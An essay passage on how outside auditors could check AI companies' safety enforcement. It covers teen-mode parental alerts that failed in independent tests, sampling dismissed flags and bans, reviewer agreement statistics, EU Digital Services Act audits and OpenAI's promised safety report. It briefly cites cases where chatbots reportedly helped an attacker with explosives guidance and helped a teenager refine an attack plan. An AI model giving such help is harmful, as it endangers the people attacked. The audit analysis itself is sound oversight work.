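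*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes conversations lasting from 15 minutes to an hour. In one, a tester wrote that she needed to make a plan to end it and stick with it. The wider testing did produce four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious the teenager's words are.

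OpenAI disputes this, saying that most of the testing may have begun and ended before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Fowler replies that OpenAI disclosed only after the tests that its systems can take several hours to activate on a newly linked account, and that some failures came well after that period.

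The accounts that produced alerts were older and also had a history of sensitive conversations, so the test can't fully separate the effect of a delay in activation from the effect of that history. In a follow-up that could, testers would link forty accounts to parents and use them for a month, half for homework and half for conversations about sadness and self-harm. They would then send the same suicidal message from all forty. If both halves produced alerts, a delay in activation probably caused the earlier failures. If only the second half did, the institute would be right that alerts depend on history, and a teenager who mentioned suicide for the first time would be poorly protected.

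Even a few hours' delay would matter to some families. A mother who links the accounts because her son frightened her at dinner would reasonably expect the alerts to work that night.

A second test supports the same conclusion, though less is public about its methods. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) summarises a November study by what it calls the Center for Countering Digital Harm, apparently CCDH. The group found that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost every case where a simulated child seemed to be in crisis. The summary doesn't give the number of accounts or how long they had been linked, so it's hard to tell whether OpenAI's objection would apply here too.

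Neither test could show why an alert failed. OpenAI sends these alerts after automated detection and human review, so the classifier might have missed the message, or a reviewer might have read it and decided it wasn't serious. Those failures need different remedies, and only OpenAI's records could show which one happened.

### What posing as a user can't test

A tester who wanted to check police referrals in the same way would have to convince OpenAI's reviewers that she was about to hurt someone. If she succeeded, police might spend hours on an invented threat and send armed officers to her home. If she failed, she would never know whether anyone had read her messages. She would also be breaking OpenAI's rule against unsolicited safety testing.

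Banned users could provide some evidence by donating their notices and chats. With 500 donated files, a researcher could check how often the company told users which rule they had broken, and whether similar chats had led to similar sanctions. But people who deserved their bans would be less willing to take part, and nobody gets a notice when a reviewer dismisses a flag. A proper audit therefore requires access to the company's records.

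### Choosing the cases

An auditor should start with a list of every decision in a given period and draw a random sample from each outcome: dismissed flags, warnings, paused accounts, bans, alerts to parents, cases investigators considered referring to police but didn't, and referrals. A sample of bans alone would show how often the company bans people wrongly, but not how often it fails to ban dangerous users.

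The auditor should oversample cases near a threshold, because reviewers are most likely to disagree about them. The auditor then has to correct for the oversampling when estimating totals. In this invented example, a company has dismissed a million flags, and the auditor reads 1,000 from each of two groups.

| Dismissed flags | Total | Read by the auditor | Wrongly dismissed | Estimated mistakes in the whole group |
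|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well below the threshold | 990,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 990 |
| Near the threshold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 500 |
| Both groups | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 51 | 1,490 |

The company wrongly dismissed an estimated 1,490 cases in a million, or 0.15 per cent. This is a better estimate than the 2.6 per cent given by dividing 51 by 2,000. About two thirds of the estimated mistakes are in the group where the auditor found only one, so a company that checked only its borderline cases would miss most of them. The estimate of 990 mistakes in that group is very uncertain because it rests on a single case. By the usual statistical standard, the true number could be anywhere from about 25 to 5,500.

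This sample would leave out people whom nobody flagged. Dangerous users are so rare that reading unflagged chats at random would almost certainly find none, and it would invade many other people's privacy. Working backwards from known attacks would be better. When the police find that an attacker used a chatbot, the auditor can check whether the company flagged the account, who looked at it and what they decided.

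Security Management mentions two cases that could start the list. The man behind the Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025 had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and avoiding the police. In Finland, a 16-year-old spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates in May 2025.

### Grading the cases blind

Independent reviewers should grade each case without knowing what the company decided or what the user did later. A reviewer who knows that the company dismissed the flag may assume it had a good reason, and one who knows that the user later killed someone will find warning signs in almost any chat.

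At least two people should grade every case, preferably with different experience, such as a former threat investigator and a psychologist who treats obsessive-compulsive disorder. They should judge severity, likelihood and intent separately before choosing a sanction. If they agree that an attack would be terrible but disagree about whether the user was joking, a more detailed severity scale won't resolve that disagreement.

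The auditor also needs to measure how often the reviewers agree, but a simple percentage is misleading when severe cases are rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 chats and each calls five of them severe, but only two chats are on both lists. The reviewers agree on 94% of the chats, even though they agree on only two of the eight that at least one of them called severe.

| | Second reviewer: severe | Second reviewer: not severe |
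|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer: severe** | 2 | 3 |
| **First reviewer: not severe** | 3 | 92 |

They agreed on 94 of the 100 chats, but on only two of the eight that at least one of them called severe.

A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each reviewer marked a random 5 per cent of the chats "severe", both would choose "severe" for 0.25 per cent of chats (0.05 × 0.05) and "not severe" for 90.25 per cent (0.95 × 0.95), so they would agree 90.5 per cent of the time by chance. With observed agreement of 94 per cent, kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

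If the second reviewer had rated none of the chats severe, the two would have agreed on 95 chats, one more than before, but kappa would have fallen to 0.

Kappa is unreliable when a sample contains few severe cases. If the reviewers in the table had agreed on three severe chats instead of two, it would have jumped to 0.58, so a reliable figure needs far more than five severe cases. Kappa also depends on how common severe cases are in the sample, so two companies' kappas can be compared only if their samples contain similar cases. And because it measures only agreement, kappa can be perfect even when the reviewers are wrong.

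### What a clean sample can prove

Anthropic reported 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025. An auditor might check 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no mistakes, but some of the others could still be wrong.

If one ban in 1,000 were wrong, each ban in the sample would have a 0.999 chance of being right. The chance that all 3,000 were right would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. Statisticians usually rule out an error rate only if the chance of such a result is below 5 per cent. The true error rate could therefore still be about 0.1 per cent, which would mean about 1,450 wrongful bans out of 1.45 million.

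As a rule of thumb, if a sample contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 divided by the sample's size. To reduce the 1,450 to 145, the auditor would have to read 30,000 bans.

A random sample is less informative when the banned accounts are of very different kinds. If 10 million of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in early 2026 belonged to spammers, a random sample of 3,000 would include only about 370 ordinary users. Finding no mistakes among those 370 would still be consistent with an error rate of about 0.8 per cent for ordinary users, or more than 11,000 wrongful bans. The auditor should sample ordinary accounts separately, and a company that reports a low error rate should also disclose what kinds of account it checked.

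### Giving every company the same cases

To compare companies, an auditor could invent 60 case files and ask OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others to decide each case under their own rules. Real cases are a poor basis for comparison because each company has different users.

The most useful files would differ by a single detail. In the first, a man writes for three days about shooting his former colleagues. In the second he also names a date, and in the third he mentions instead that the story is for a writing class. The fourth is a French translation of the first. If a company bans the man who writes in French but only warns the one who writes in English, it can't explain the harsher penalty by a difference between the users. The files should also include minor violations and breaches of business rules, to check whether a company punishes someone who helps train a rival's model more heavily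 than someone who asks for a threatening note.

Reviewers who know they are taking a test will probably be more careful than usual, so the company could put the invented files into the normal queue. One manager would know which files are invented and could stop a referral before it reaches the police. The files should also go through the automated tools first, since human reviewers can't decide a case that nothing has flagged.

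### Following referrals to their outcome

For each referral, an auditor should record whether the police could identify the user, how long that took, whether they found a weapon or a plan, and whether anyone got hurt when they visited. Arrests alone would be a bad measure, because a conversation with an officer might stop someone who intended violence, and the record would then look the same as if that person had been harmless.

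An auditor could learn more by comparing people the company almost referred to the police with people who were never close to being referred. Suppose the police arrested 12 of 200 people in the first group for violence over the following year, and one of 200 in the second. That would suggest the company had set its threshold for referral too high, because it had found a dangerous group and not reported them.

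The auditor would need police records for this, but the company can't simply give the police a list of people it decided not to report. A national statistics office could match the names against the records and return only totals, although matching would fail for users who gave a false name.

### What makes an audit difficult

Privacy is the hardest of these problems. Most dismissed flags involve harmless people, whose chats may be about an affair or suicidal thoughts, and an audit lets another stranger read them. Auditors could work on the company's own computers, copy nothing and see no account names. But if details such as the name of a school were removed, auditors might grade a case wrongly, because such details make a threat credible. Limiting the audit to a small sample of chats is a better way to protect privacy than editing them heavily.

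Chats may also be deleted before an auditor can check them. If a company deleted chats 30 days after dismissing the flags on them, an auditor who came once a year could examine only the last month's. OpenAI has agreed not to retain any data from some of its business customers. When a company dismisses flags on other accounts, it could keep one flagged chat in every thousand for a year. It should tell users, because it would keep some harmless people's chats longer than they expect.

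An auditor can't lawfully collect CSAM images to grade them. They can still check much of the process without seeing any images, using records of how long the company took to report a match and whether the report included enough information to locate the offence. NCMEC's staff could grade a sample of the reports. A company could also add the fingerprint of a harmless picture to the list it checks uploads against. The auditor could then upload the picture and see whether the system catches it.

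Thresholds are a smaller problem, because an auditor can see them in confidence and publish only whether the company followed them. But companies might game the audit. A company judged on how many of its bans are overturned could improve its figure by rejecting more appeals, which is a good reason to publish several measures together.

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient if it wants next year's contract. ABC News notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, yet the group still rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for children. That is encouraging, but a charity with many donors can risk offending one of them more easily than an auditor can risk offending its one large client. It would be safer for a regulator to choose the auditor and collect the fee from the company.

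### Audits and researcher access under the DSA

ChatGPT will soon have to undergo some outside auditing in the EU. The European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and it has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT seems to be the only stand-alone AI chatbot with this status. Grok comes under the same rules partly through X, and Anthropic says Claude's EU audience is well below the threshold for designation.

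OpenAI must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, mental well-being and public security. It must also have an independent audit at least once a year and respond to the auditor's recommendations, according to Search Engine Journal. The DSA requires the company to pay for the audit but forbids fees that depend on the result. These duties start in January 2027, so the public may not see a first audit report before 2028.

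*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two ways for outside researchers to get data. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a regulator can request data to study systemic risks and whether OpenAI's measures against them are adequate. Under Article 40(12), others, including researchers at non-profit organisations, can get data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Dismissed flags and reviewers' notes aren't public, so only vetted researchers would have a chance of seeing them. OpenAI could still ask to change a request if the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, and it would probably make that argument about its thresholds.

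How much of ChatGPT the designation covers is also unsettled. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the chat function doesn't necessarily search the web, and that the decision doesn't appear to separate chat from search. They see a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but nobody has decided this. If the man with a grudge asks ChatGPT to find his manager's address, it may search the web, but it can write a threatening note without searching. It would be strange if an auditor could examine only the request for the address. The European Commission says it gains powers to investigate the service and, where applicable, any related system, so it may be able to settle the question.

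A DSA audit checks compliance with the law, so even one covering the whole product might not check whether OpenAI made the right decisions. OpenAI could pass by showing that it had assessed the risk of violence and taken reasonable measures, without anyone grading a sample of the flags it dismissed. If Article 18's duty to report suspected threats to life applies to chats, the auditor would also have to check whether OpenAI had met that duty.

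US Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO's test, wants Congress to block models that lack adequate safeguards and require companies to report illegal activity to the police. None of the proposals that Raw Story lists would let outsiders check how companies decide what to report.

### OpenAI's Community Safety Report

OpenAI has promised to publish more about its decisions on violence. According to Rijo, its first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, with updates every six months. OpenAI says it will explain how it trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and other safety problems. It has also promised anonymised examples, an account of new measures, and "relevant data".

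The company hasn't committed to any particular figure. Rijo points out that it hasn't promised referrals by country, bans, the number of chats that ChatGPT ended, or error rates for its age prediction. An auditor would need at least these figures:

| Figure | What it would help to check |
|---|---|
| Flags, human reviews and dismissals | How many cases drop out at each stage |
| Warnings, pauses and bans, by type and severity | Whether heavier sanctions follow greater harm |
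| Referrals by country, type of threat and outcome | Whether reports reach the right people and help |
| Cases investigated but not referred | How selective the referral test is |
| Error rates from random samples, with sample sizes | Mistakes that never lead to an appeal |
| Agreement between reviewers | Whether similar cases get similar treatment |
| Time from flag to decision | Whether a warning could arrive before an attack |
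| Banned users who returned, and how soon OpenAI found them | Whether bans last |
| Alerts sent to parents, and how quickly | Whether the failures in outside tests are typical |

Most of these are counts that OpenAI should be able to take from its own systems, so it would have little excuse for leaving them out. Error rates and reviewer agreement take more work because someone has to grade the cases again. OpenAI could reasonably leave those for a later edition if it said when it would publish them.

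OpenAI announced on 30 October that its newest safeguards would start to roll out over the following weeks, so the first edition can include at most about two months of chats that ChatGPT ended over violence. Readers will need the second edition to see whether the number is rising.

The anonymised examples could be useful, depending on who picks them. If OpenAI chooses ten cases, it will probably choose ones that it handled well or that teach an interesting lesson. An outside statistician could instead draw ten dismissed flags, ten bans and ten referrals at random, and OpenAI could publish a short summary of each. Thirty cases are far too few to estimate an error rate, but readers would see ordinary decisions for the first time, including some that OpenAI might not have wanted to show.
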